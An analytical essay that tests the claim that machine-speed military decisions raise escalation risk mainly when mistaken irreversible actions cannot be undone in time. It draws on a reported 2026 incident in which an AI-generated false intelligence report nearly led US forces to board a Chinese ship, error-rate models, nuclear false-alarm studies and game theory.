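# Irreversible Actions, Decision Speed and the Risk of Escalation

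## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope, as when two navies that have been shadowing each other begin to shoot. Armed forces now use software to sort intelligence, pick targets and, in some defensive systems, fire weapons. A common worry is that a conflict moving at the speed of software could escalate before anyone has time to stop it. A narrower causal claim is that fast decisions raise the risk of escalation mainly when nobody can undo a mistaken action before the opponent responds. This claim implies a design rule that decisions people can take back should run at machine speed, and only those they cannot take back should be slowed or checked.

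### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

The claim can be applied to a near miss during the US war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the error occurred. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot with intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, which made it look like any other report.

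Commanders took the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's error and called off the operation. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, this happened before US forces took any action on the water, and the ship sailed on. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

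All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name, and some of it from fewer. CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the boarding preparations to two of the four, and the airborne planes to one of those two and one other. ynet's retelling, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), instead attributes both details to all four. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators have since asked for investigations by inspectors general, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently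 establish what happened.

The line that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and there is some reason to discount it. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) reports that in November 2025 US special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean that was carrying goods from China to Iran. They destroyed the cargo and, according to Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*, later let the vessel proceed. No war with China followed, so a boarding does not lead to war by itself. The two cases do differ, since a ship coming from China need not be a Chinese ship, and in 2025 US officials described a real military cargo.

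The stage the 2026 operation had reached matters for the claim because officials could still reverse it. They could withdraw the report, turn the aircraft round and stand the boarding teams down, with only some wasted fuel and embarrassment. They could not have undone the next step, which was to put armed Americans on a Chinese ship.

### Tempo, windows and gates

Decision tempo is the number of decisions that a system, whether a program, a staff of officers or both, makes and carries out per unit of time. Tempo varied widely in the Iran war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of about one every minute and a half. The naval blockade of Iranian ports moved far more slowly. *U.S. says it disabled merchant ship attempting to breach blockade on Iran* (Xinhua, 2026) gives Central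 Command's figures of 158 merchant ships redirected and six disabled between July, when the blockade resumed, and late November, or a little over one ship a day.

The correction window is the time between a mistaken action and the moment when undoing it no longer helps, often because the opponent has responded. For the aircraft in the Chinese ship case, the window would have closed when the boarding party reached the deck, or earlier if the Chinese side had noticed the preparations and reacted. Windows can be much shorter. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reconstructs an episode in which the cruiser fired on two friendly jets within about a minute. The window there was at most the flight time of a missile.

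A lasting error is a mistaken action that nobody undoes within its correction window. Launching the aircraft was a mistake but not a lasting error. Whether a mistake becomes a lasting error depends on timing as well as on the kind of action, so even an order that is easy to cancel becomes one if nobody notices in time that it was wrong.

A gate is a check, delay or second approval that an action must pass before anyone carries it out. The officials' late look at the intelligence served as a gate, but it is doubtful that anyone had designed it as one. What prompted them to look is not public. CNN's sources, as relayed by The Maritime Executive, said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. On that evidence, the officials may have caught the error as much by luck as by procedure.

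### What people can take back

The claim sorts actions into three classes, according to what can be done about them afterwards.

| Class | Meaning | Everyday example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | People can fully undo the effects at small cost | Moving a file to a computer's recycle bin | Launching aircraft and recalling them before they act |
| Compensable | Nobody can undo the action, but someone can partly make good the harm | A courier loses a parcel and refunds the sender | Wrecking a merchant ship's propulsion without hurting the crew |
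| Irreversible | Nobody can undo the main effects or make them good | A vet puts down the wrong dog | A missile strike that kills people |

The blockade provides an example of compensable harm. On 26 November 2026 a US aircraft fired at the stern of a Palau-flagged ship, the Pacific Archer, and disabled its propulsion. Central Command said that the civilian crew was unharmed. The owner can repair the engine, and a government can pay for the repair. The strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war is an example of irreversible harm. By Keating's account, it killed more than 150 people, most of them children, probably because of outdated data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, one of the failures investigators found was that the strike's planners missed an analyst's note about the building. The correct information was available before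 the strike, but it could not undo the deaths afterwards.

An action's class can depend on what happens after the order is given. A redirected merchant ship can turn round again, but its owner has lost days, and at some point the delay becomes a harm to compensate. Boarding the Chinese ship is harder to classify. The United States could have apologised, paid and let the ship go if the crew had submitted, but the same order would have been irreversible if a sailor had resisted and died. Nobody giving the order could have known which would happen, so anyone who wants to gate irreversible actions has to include those that might plausibly turn out to be irreversible, which makes the class larger than it first looks.

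### Ladders and two kinds of unwanted escalation

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder whose rungs are hostile actions, ordered from mild to extreme. *Back to the Brink*, a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS, treats each rung as a new threshold and adds sideways moves into other places, times or domains. Some gaps between rungs are firebreaks, meaning that both sides recognise crossing them as a change in kind. The standard example is the first use of nuclear weapons. An action's height on the ladder doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A government can cancel a nuclear alert, which is high on the ladder, but a death in a scuffle between coastguards is permanent even though it is low on the ladder.

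*Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND monograph by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues for the US Air Force, draws on historical cases from the First World War to Somalia. Its abstract, reprinted in Small Wars Journal, lists deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation as mechanisms that leaders need to dampen. The last two are easy to confuse. Escalation is accidental when it results from an action that nobody in authority intended, such as a patrol straying over a border because its navigation failed. It is inadvertent when someone intended the action but the opponent finds it more threatening than they meant it to be.

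If the boarding had gone ahead and China had responded with force, the escalation would have been inadvertent, even though it began with a software error. Commanders meant to board the ship but were wrong about what it carried. A gate that checks only whether the right person approved an action will stop much accidental escalation, but it would have allowed this operation, which needed a check on the evidence.

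### Three propositions

Broken into parts that evidence could contradict, the claim reads:

1. Errors that people undo in time rarely escalate.
2. Speed adds risk mainly by producing more lasting errors.
3. Gating only irreversible actions removes most of that risk at little cost in speed.

The Chinese ship case is consistent with the proposition about undone errors, but it is weak evidence for it. MIT CIS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. If hardly any errors lead to war, it is unsurprising that corrected ones do not. A fair test would compare corrected errors with lasting ones and look at outcomes well short of war, such as a raised alert or a retaliatory strike. It would also use errors that the opponent noticed, since a government cannot retaliate for something it did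 not notice. There is no public sign that China knew about the aircraft at the time.

The proposition about speed is more contentious. Lasting errors increase with the tempo, the error rate and the share of errors that nobody undoes in time, and a faster system can increase both the number of mistakes and the share left uncorrected. If speed adds risk mostly in this way, then raising the tempo while holding lasting errors constant should add little risk. The proposition attributes much of the danger of machine speed to uncorrected mistakes, whereas AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as separate mechanisms.

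The ship incident cannot settle this, because only the chatbot was fast, and people made the decisions to launch and to stop. Comparing fast militaries with slow ones would not settle it either. Horowitz (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states with less confidence in their second-strike capability (their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. A state that is worried about its deterrent may also be quicker to escalate for reasons unrelated to software, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute that escalation to speed.

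Whether the gating proposition holds depends heavily on the mix of actions. In the blockade, six of 164 ships came under disabling fire, less than four per cent, so carefully checking every shot would have delayed very little. On the first day of the air war, however, nearly all of the 1,000 strikes were irreversible. If one team needed ten minutes to check a strike properly, it would need almost a week to check that day's strikes, and checking them all within the day would take seven teams working around the clock. Armed forces will not readily give up such speed. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026, in Schuler's summary, covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

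The rule as worded also has a gap, because it requires slowing irreversible actions but doesn't cover compensable ones. An officer who expected a peaceful boarding, with an apology and compensation available if things went wrong, could have read the rule as permission to proceed without a check.

### Rival explanations and the evidence that could separate them

The error rate may matter most, in which case better intelligence would do more good than any gate. Speed may harm judgement whatever the action. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, implies this when it lists shortened decision windows among the things that turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. Or the opponent's interpretation may matter more than whether anyone can undo the act. Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* supports this view, warning that a state can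 mistake a threat made in response to its own behaviour for unprovoked malice.

The Chinese ship episode fits each of these explanations. The chatbot was wrong, which is an error-rate problem. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is a problem of judgement that can arise without great speed. And a boarding would have been dangerous because of how Beijing would have interpreted it. Even controlled comparisons can be ambiguous. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics of Conflict Escalation* summarises findings by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg that the loss of a drone tends to draw milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. This favours the claim, because a drone, unlike a pilot, can be replaced with money. But shooting at a machine may also look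 less hostile than shooting at a person, in which case interpretation explains the result just as well.

The main evidence on errors that were undone is historical. It consists of false alarms, such as the one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged to be false in 1983, and cases where governments recalled forces in time. Survey experiments can add to this evidence by asking people how they would respond to an attack that the other side quickly reversed. The historical record is biased because corrected errors mostly stay secret, and this bias is hard to fix. The ship incident became public only after months, and only because people talked to reporters.

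Formal models help assess the proposition about speed by showing how lasting errors build up and how two error-prone opponents would respond to them, given assumptions about how each reads the other. Financial markets and software updates provide real counts of fast mistakes and correction times, though usually without an armed opponent. Wargames can simulate that opponent and vary the time pressure, but their players know that nobody will die. The gating proposition is the easiest to measure directly, since engineers can build a system that stops only for irreversible actions, then count what it catches and time how long it waits. Such a test takes the list of irreversible actions as given, and for military use somebody has to draw up that list from an analysis of the escalation ladder.

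## How error rate, speed and time to correct combine

The number of lasting errors depends on five quantities: the decision tempo λ, the share p of decisions that are wrong, the share q of actions that are irreversible, the time D someone needs to notice a mistake and undo it, and the correction window W. D and W vary from one mistake to the next, so the count depends on P(D > W), the probability that a correction takes longer than the window allows.

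A system that makes λ decisions a day makes λp mistakes a day. A share q of these are irreversible, and every one of them lasts. The rest are reversible and last only if the correction comes too late. Adding the two groups gives L, the number of lasting errors a day:

L = λp[q + (1 − q)P(D > W)]

The formula assumes that mistakes are equally common among reversible and irreversible actions. It has no separate term for compensable actions. Strictly, these belong in q because nobody can undo them, but the example below leaves them out.

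### A human desk and a machine

Suppose a desk of officers makes 200 decisions a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, while a machine makes 100,000 a day and gets 0.1 per cent wrong. Suppose also that 1 per cent of actions are irreversible in both cases, though this share varies a good deal between real systems.

| | Human desk, slow opponent | Machine, slow opponent | Machine, fast opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
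| Mistakes a day | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Irreversible mistakes | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversible mistakes | 3.96 | 99 | 99 |
| Share of reversible mistakes undone in time | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Reversible mistakes that last | 0.2 | 4.95 | 49.5 |
| Lasting errors a day | 0.24 | 5.95 | 50.5 |

The machine makes one-twentieth as many mistakes per decision as the officers, but it decides 500 times as fast, so it produces 25 times as many lasting errors each day. To produce no more lasting errors per day than the officers, it could make at most one mistake in every 25,000 decisions.

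The machine is much safer per decision. On a fixed list of 1,000 decisions, the desk will make about 20 mistakes and the machine one. Higher tempo therefore adds lasting errors when it leads to more decisions. If it only speeds up the same decisions, a more accurate machine reduces the total number of lasting errors, provided that people still have time to notice each mistake.

Between the last two columns nothing about the machine changes. The opponent simply responds sooner. How much sooner depends on how correction times vary, and a common simplification is that they follow an exponential distribution, in which most corrections are quick and a few take very long. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, make this assumption about the time officers need to recognise a false missile alarm. If m is the mean correction time and the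 window is fixed, then

P(D > W) = e^(−W/m)

The window must be about three times as long as the mean correction time for 95 per cent of mistakes to be undone in time, but only 0.7 times as long for half of them. If the mean correction time is ten minutes and an opponent cuts the window from thirty minutes to seven, the machine moves from the middle column to the last. Lasting errors rise more than eightfold when the opponent becomes about four times as fast.

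A faster opponent can thus make reversible actions irreversible in effect. The share of mistakes that last, given by the expression in square brackets, rises from about 6 per cent to just over 50 per cent, although 99 per cent of the machine's actions are still nominally reversible. A list of reversible actions that planners drew up against a slow opponent will include too many actions once that opponent automates. But if software helps the officers find and undo mistakes in a quarter of the time, they regain roughly what they lost.

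If a reviewer checks every irreversible action and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, irreversible errors fall from 1 a day to 0.1. But the machine takes 1,000 irreversible actions a day, and at three minutes each, reviewing them takes 50 hours a day. That requires more than two people working around the clock, without allowing for the mistakes that overloaded reviewers miss.

The gate removes only 0.9 lasting errors a day, out of 5.95 against the slow opponent or 50.5 against the fast one. Against the slow opponent, raising the share of reversible mistakes undone in time from 95 to 99 per cent would remove almost four a day. In this example, gating irreversible actions therefore does not remove most of the risk if risk means the number of lasting errors, but it can if risk means the harm they do. The gate removes more than half the harm against the slow opponent if an irreversible error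 does at least 6.2 times as much damage as a reversible one that is not undone in time, and against the fast opponent if it does at least 62 times as much.

When someone corrects a reversible mistake in time, the only harm may be a wasted flight. If the mistake lasts, the opponent may already have responded, and the harm then includes whatever the response does. Comparing a strike that kills people with a wasted flight leaves out that harm, so the strike may seem to meet either threshold more easily than it does.

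### Clusters of mistakes and changing error rates

L is an average, and correlation between mistakes changes when they happen without changing how many the machine makes on average. A machine that averages 100 mistakes a day might spread them evenly, or it might make none for 364 days and then 36,500 on the day after a faulty software update. People who can undo 100 mistakes in a day cannot undo 36,500, so D grows just when they need it to be short. An opponent who would ignore one stray patrol may also mistake fifty on the same morning for an attack.

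Gates are also weaker when the reviewer relies on the same faulty intelligence as the machine, because the reviewer will then tend to approve the machine's mistakes. A 90 per cent catch rate measured in tests with unrelated errors will not hold. *Probabilistic models for warning of national security crises*, a dissertation on when intelligence analysts should raise an alarm, includes such dependencies among signals in the calculation, because two reports that share an origin are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

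A fault in the American missile warning system in June 1980 shows how one error can look like several. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, traces it to a single failed chip in a computer that carried warnings to other command posts from NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The chip put random digits in the field for the number of missiles detected, and screens at two command posts showed attacks. Officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds, partly because the posts were receiving different information and NORAD's own screens showed nothing. If the chip had sent the same plausible number everywhere, the officers would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

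The error rate can also change with time and circumstances. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system, so a value of p measured on a mature system is too low for a new one. McDermott (2026) argues that AI and hypersonic missiles heighten the risk of misperception and miscalculation and increase time pressure. If time pressure makes people judge worse, a shorter window raises L in two ways, because it leaves less time for corrections and produces more mistakes to correct. The formula can include both effects, but a gate on irreversible actions does not reduce the extra mistakes among reversible ones.

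### What waiting is worth

Whether a gate is worth the delay depends on what people learn during it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that nobody could restore after development and whose value would become clearer later. They showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should develop less than the expected benefits alone would justify, because development removes the chance to use what people learn later.

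Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), extended the idea to business investment. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which is a right to buy later at a known price. Investing uses up the option, so the expected profit has to cover both the project's cost and the option's value.

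Suppose, for example, that a report like the one about the Chinese ship is true with probability 0.92. Acting on it gains 10 if it is true and loses 100 if it is false.

- Acting at once is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2.
- Waiting to learn the truth cuts the gain to 7 but avoids the loss, so it is worth 0.92 × 7 = 6.44.
- If the commander could undo a mistake for 5, acting at once would be worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 8.8.

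A commander who acts whenever the average result of acting is positive would act here, and would get 5.24 less than by waiting. If mistakes can be undone, acting immediately becomes better than waiting, which is the economic case for making reversible decisions quickly.

Let f be the probability that the report is false and k the loss from acting on a false one. Waiting is better as long as delay reduces the gain by less than kf/(1 − f). For the irreversible action, the numbers above give a limit of 8.7, so waiting is better until delay has removed 87 per cent of the original gain. For the reversible action the limit is 0.43, so a delay that removes even 5 per cent of the gain is too long. The size of the gain doesn't affect the limit, although a larger gain may well shrink faster with delay.

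Even a mediocre check is worth having when the possible loss is so much larger than the gain. If waiting still cuts the gain to 7 and the check never rejects a true report, it needs to catch only about 35 per cent of false reports to be better than taking the irreversible action immediately.

The value of being able to undo a mistake depends on the chance of correcting it in time. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 5 if it is corrected in time and 100 if it is not. With a 95 per cent chance of correcting in time, acting at once is worth 8.42, which is better than waiting. At 50 per cent, its value falls to 5 and waiting is better. The break-even chance is about 69 per cent. An opponent who responds faster can lower the chance enough that an action that should run at machine speed needs a gate instead, unless the opponent also greatly increases the loss from delay. With a 50 per cent chance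 of correction, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss from delay exceeds about 4.6.

Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that the irreversibility effect does not always hold. His conditions concern the value of committing a little more now, as a function of the beliefs the decision-maker may hold later. The prospect of better information calls for a smaller commitment today if this function is concave (curves downwards) and a larger one if it is convex (curves upwards). This is because better information spreads later beliefs further apart, which lowers the average of a concave function and raises the average of a convex one. If the function is neither concave nor convex, better information can call for either a smaller or a larger commitment.

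Armed forces face both kinds of case. Once they have bombed a building, later information can't improve the decision. Sending aircraft towards a suspect ship makes later information more useful because crews already nearby can act on it, so the prospect of better intelligence may be a reason to launch sooner. The ship example also assumes that the commander will learn the truth whether or not anyone acts. If only a boarding party could find out what was in the hold, the commander would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a government fears that incoming missiles will destroy its own missiles before it can fire them.

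### False missile alarms against the clock

NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks, points out that nobody can recall a nuclear ballistic missile after launch. A government warned of an attack can correct a false alarm only before it orders a launch. Here, D is the time officers need to show that the alarm is false, and W is the time left before leaders must launch or risk losing their missiles on the ground.

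Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used a mathematical model of the sequence from alarm to launch to compare these two times. They concluded that in a major crisis there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless a country adopted launch-on-warning. From NORAD's figures on false alarms, they estimated that under such a policy, an alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

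Launch-on-warning leaves leaders more time to decide than launch-under-attack because, as Barrett and colleagues define the terms, it requires less evidence. It needs a warning from only one kind of sensor, either satellites that detect a rocket's heat or radars that track the missile, while launch-under-attack requires both kinds to agree. Waiting for the second sensor screens out more false alarms but uses up minutes that leaders could have spent deciding. Once a missile is in the air, a country therefore can't both lower p and leave more of W for the decision.

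In their *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) reuse the decision times of Wallace and colleagues and put the mean time to resolve an alarm between one and six minutes. The last column of the table applies the exponential formula to the best-guess decision times, with a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes.

| Country receiving the alarm | Apparent attack | Sensors required | Best-guess decision time (range), in minutes | Alarms still unresolved |
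|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missiles | Both kinds | 15.25 (8–22.5) | 1.3% |
| United States | Land-based missiles | One kind | 20.25 (15–25.5) | 0.3% |
| United States | Submarine missiles | Both kinds | 0 (0–2.5) | 100% |
| United States | Submarine missiles | One kind | 3.25 (0–5.5) | 40% |
| Soviet Union or Russia | Land-based missiles | Both kinds | 11 (2–20) | 4.3% |
| Soviet Union or Russia | Land-based missiles | One kind | 16 (9–23) | 1.0% |
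| Soviet Union or Russia | Submarine missiles | Either policy | 0 (0–1) | 100% |

The position of the submarines matters far more than the choice of policy, because missiles launched from the other side of the world leave time to resolve nearly every alarm, while missiles launched from just off the coast leave hardly any time.

It is harder to decide how many alarms to count. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US naval officer's master's thesis, gives NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. NORAD held 43 missile display conferences to evaluate possible threats in 1977 and 255 in 1983, with a total of 999 over the whole period. Only six events went as far as the next stage, a threat assessment conference, all between 1978 and 1980.

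At the 1983 rate, a thirty-day crisis would include about 21 display conferences. If each had about a one in thirty chance of outlasting the window, there would be an even chance that at least one did. The 50 per cent estimate is therefore less extraordinary than it sounds, provided that an unresolved display conference counts as a warning of attack.

Marsh disputes this. She describes an earlier model, from 1984, in which Sennott and Crissey count every display conference as a false alarm and assume that retaliation follows automatically if a conference lasts too long. NORAD used "false alarm" only for displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for territory it defended. Marsh attributes the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet test launches and new criteria for holding conferences, and she objects that the modellers left out the people who judge each warning. The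 two definitions give counts that differ by a factor of more than 160, so the choice of definition matters more than any refinement of the mathematics.

The broader count has some merit in a crisis, because officers could take an alarm they would dismiss in peacetime much more seriously. According to Barrett and colleagues, who draw on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, NORAD gave strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack the same weight as satellites or radar, and positive indications from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a tense week, intelligence could supply one of those indications before any sensor failed. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

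Marsh's calculation assumes peacetime and produces very different results for the two policies. She estimates that there is about one serious false alarm a year. Under launch-on-warning, the expected time until an accidental war could be as short as a year if a president acted on a single unconfirmed warning. She calls this a lower bound because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

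Under launch-under-attack, a mistaken launch requires two separate false alarms close together. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive and the launch order takes at least three to carry out, so the second alarm must come within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random at a rate of one a year, the probability that a second alarm follows the first in time is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051. The expected wait for such a pair is 19,467 years.

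This figure depends almost entirely on the alarms being independent. If one serious alarm in a thousand had a cause that also set off a matching alarm on the other kind of sensor, the expected wait would fall to about 950 years. Marsh thought her estimate was cautious because she had counted pairs of alarms from the same kind of sensor, which would not satisfy the policy. But shared causes could easily make the true wait shorter than her estimate.

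For submarine missiles, her expected wait rises to 58,400 years, because the shorter flight leaves only nine minutes for a second alarm to arrive. Yet by her own timeline, a president facing such an attack would have two and a half minutes to decide, or none. A shorter flight lowers the risk in her calculation because she counts coinciding alarms and leaves out the chance that officers fail to resolve an alarm in time, which was central to the model by Wallace and colleagues.

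Barrett and colleagues combined the two concerns in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. Their median estimate of the annual probability of a mistaken US or Russian launch was 0.009, with a 90 per cent range from 0.0002 to 0.07. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.003.

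They also varied the window alone, keeping the number of alarms and the time needed to resolve them the same. They supposed that both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and that each could trust the other to have done so. The median risk fell from 0.009 to 0.003, and in the version where only crises are dangerous it fell tenfold. Taking both countries' missiles off alert half the time only roughly halved the risk.

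This result agrees with the proposition that speed adds risk mainly through lasting errors, but largely because the model assumes that unresolved alarms are what makes crises dangerous. The alarm data were thirty years old. No leader has ever launched on a false warning, so the calculations allow the probability of doing so in a crisis to be anything from 0 to 1. By the paper's own test, 37 years without a war started this way rules out only average annual probabilities above 0.08.

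Governments still face a choice between more reliable warning and more time. The Nautilus Institute (2026), summarising an instruction from US Strategic Command, describes a regional warning doctrine that accepts possible false warnings in return for time to alert. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study by Chambers, Warden and colleagues that Congress called for, examines the benefits and risks of giving the president longer to decide.

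Whether waiting is worth the risk depends on what a country loses by it. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack in any case, so the option to launch early makes nuclear use more likely only when the alarm is false. On this view, the case for waiting is strongest because delay does little harm compared with a mistaken launch, which could be catastrophic. This holds only if enough weapons would survive an attack and leaders could still give orders. Borning notes that more accurate missiles do not threaten submarines at sea, but early launch appeals to planners partly because an attack might prevent a coordinated response.

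In these calculations the opponent mainly sets the deadline. Barrett and colleagues assume that the probability of a crisis does not depend on what either side does during one. Borning instead treats the two countries' forces as a single interacting system, in which an alert on one side can set off an alert on the other. When the failed chip caused a false alarm and about 100 American bomber crews were sent to start their engines, Pentagon officials saw no discernible rise in Soviet readiness, but they would not promise the same for the next false alarm.

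## Game theory of two opponents who can make mistakes

When each side responds to what the other has just done, one mistake can cause many hostile acts. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

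The players could be two navies in disputed waters. Cooperating means keeping their distance, and defecting means harassing the other side's ships with close passes. Either navy can pull its ships back at any time, so planners would probably classify harassment as reversible.

### How one mistake echoes

A simple strategy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Suppose both navies play tit-for-tat and navy A harasses a ship by mistake in round 2.

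| Round | Navy A | Navy B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both start peacefully |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | A makes a mistake |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | B copies A's mistake |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | A copies B's retaliation |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | B copies A's retaliation |

The navies keep taking turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake. Meanwhile, each averages a payoff of 2.5 a round instead of 3. If the next mistake is accidental restraint, both navies cooperate again, but if it is accidental harassment, both defect in every round.

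If both sides play tit-for-tat and every move is equally likely to go wrong, their long-run average payoff is 2.25, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin. The average is the same whether one move in a hundred goes wrong or one in a million, because rarer mistakes only delay the decline. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs much worse even at arbitrarily low error rates.

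The long-run average score depends more on the ratio between the two kinds of mistake than on how often mistakes happen. Let ρ be the rate of accidental attacks divided by the rate of accidental restraint. With these payoffs, a formula from *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives an average score of (ρ² + 5ρ + 3)/(1 + ρ)². The average is 1.29 if accidental attacks are nine times as common as accidental restraint, and 2.89 if they are one-ninth as common.

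Navy A's mistake did no permanent damage, but the error lasted because B responded before A could reverse it. This fits the claim that timing matters. It gives less support to the design rule, which would let software make these moves at machine speed. Two automated systems playing tit-for-tat could retaliate hundreds of times before an officer noticed the first retaliation.

### Generosity and contrition

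One remedy is to forgive some defections. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after its opponent defects. Molander found that a player can do this without inviting exploitation. How large g can safely be depends on what an opponent could gain by exploiting it.

- An opponent who always defects scores 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4g. Steady cooperation scores 3, so constant defection pays only if g is above 1/2.
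- An opponent who defects every other round scores 5 each time, because the generous player is returning the previous round's cooperation. In the round after, the opponent cooperates and scores 3 if the generous player forgives and 0 otherwise, which averages 3g. Two rounds of cooperation score 6, so alternating pays only if 5 + 3g is more than 6, or g is above 1/3.

The lower limit applies, so a player can safely forgive up to one defection in three. Forgiving less gives no extra protection against these two opponents and makes feuds last longer. When both players forgive a third of defections, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average, and a third of mistakes lead to none.

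In a 1992 computer experiment described by Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested generosity. They started with 99 random strategies and one that was almost tit-for-tat, and let the higher-scoring ones spread. Strategies close to constant defection did best at first, but the near-copy of tit-for-tat then overtook them. Much later, the strategy closest to always returning cooperation and forgiving one defection in three replaced it.

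The one-in-three limit on forgiveness applies only to these payoffs. If a player who cooperates against a defector scores −10 instead of 0, the limit rises to one in two, because each retaliation hurts more and fewer are needed to deter cheating. If a lone defector scores 5.9 instead of 5, the limit falls to one in thirty. When weapons greatly increase the reward for a surprise attack, an opponent can therefore forgive only rarely without encouraging one.

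Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the naval example, A would cooperate in round 4 instead of copying B, and peace would return after a single retaliation. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and a strategy called Pavlov, which switches moves whenever the last round's score was low. They found that generosity worked well against players who had not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition was even more effective at restoring cooperation with players who had.

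Two Pavlov players also recover quickly. After A's mistake, both defect once, score badly and return to cooperation. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that Pavlov outperforms generous tit-for-tat but is vulnerable to opponents who always defect. Such an opponent can exploit a Pavlov player in every other round, so Pavlov is a poor choice for a country that doubts its rival's intentions.

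Contrition works only if the side at fault knows it made a mistake. If B's sensors wrongly report harassment, A has nothing to regret and will treat B's retaliation as unprovoked. Contrition therefore suits accidental escalation better than inadvertent escalation. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship, commanders could have shown contrition only after a search had proved them wrong.

Generosity does not require the two sides to agree about who was at fault, but people are more likely to forgive a defection if they are told that other players sometimes make mistakes. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) reports the same behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4.

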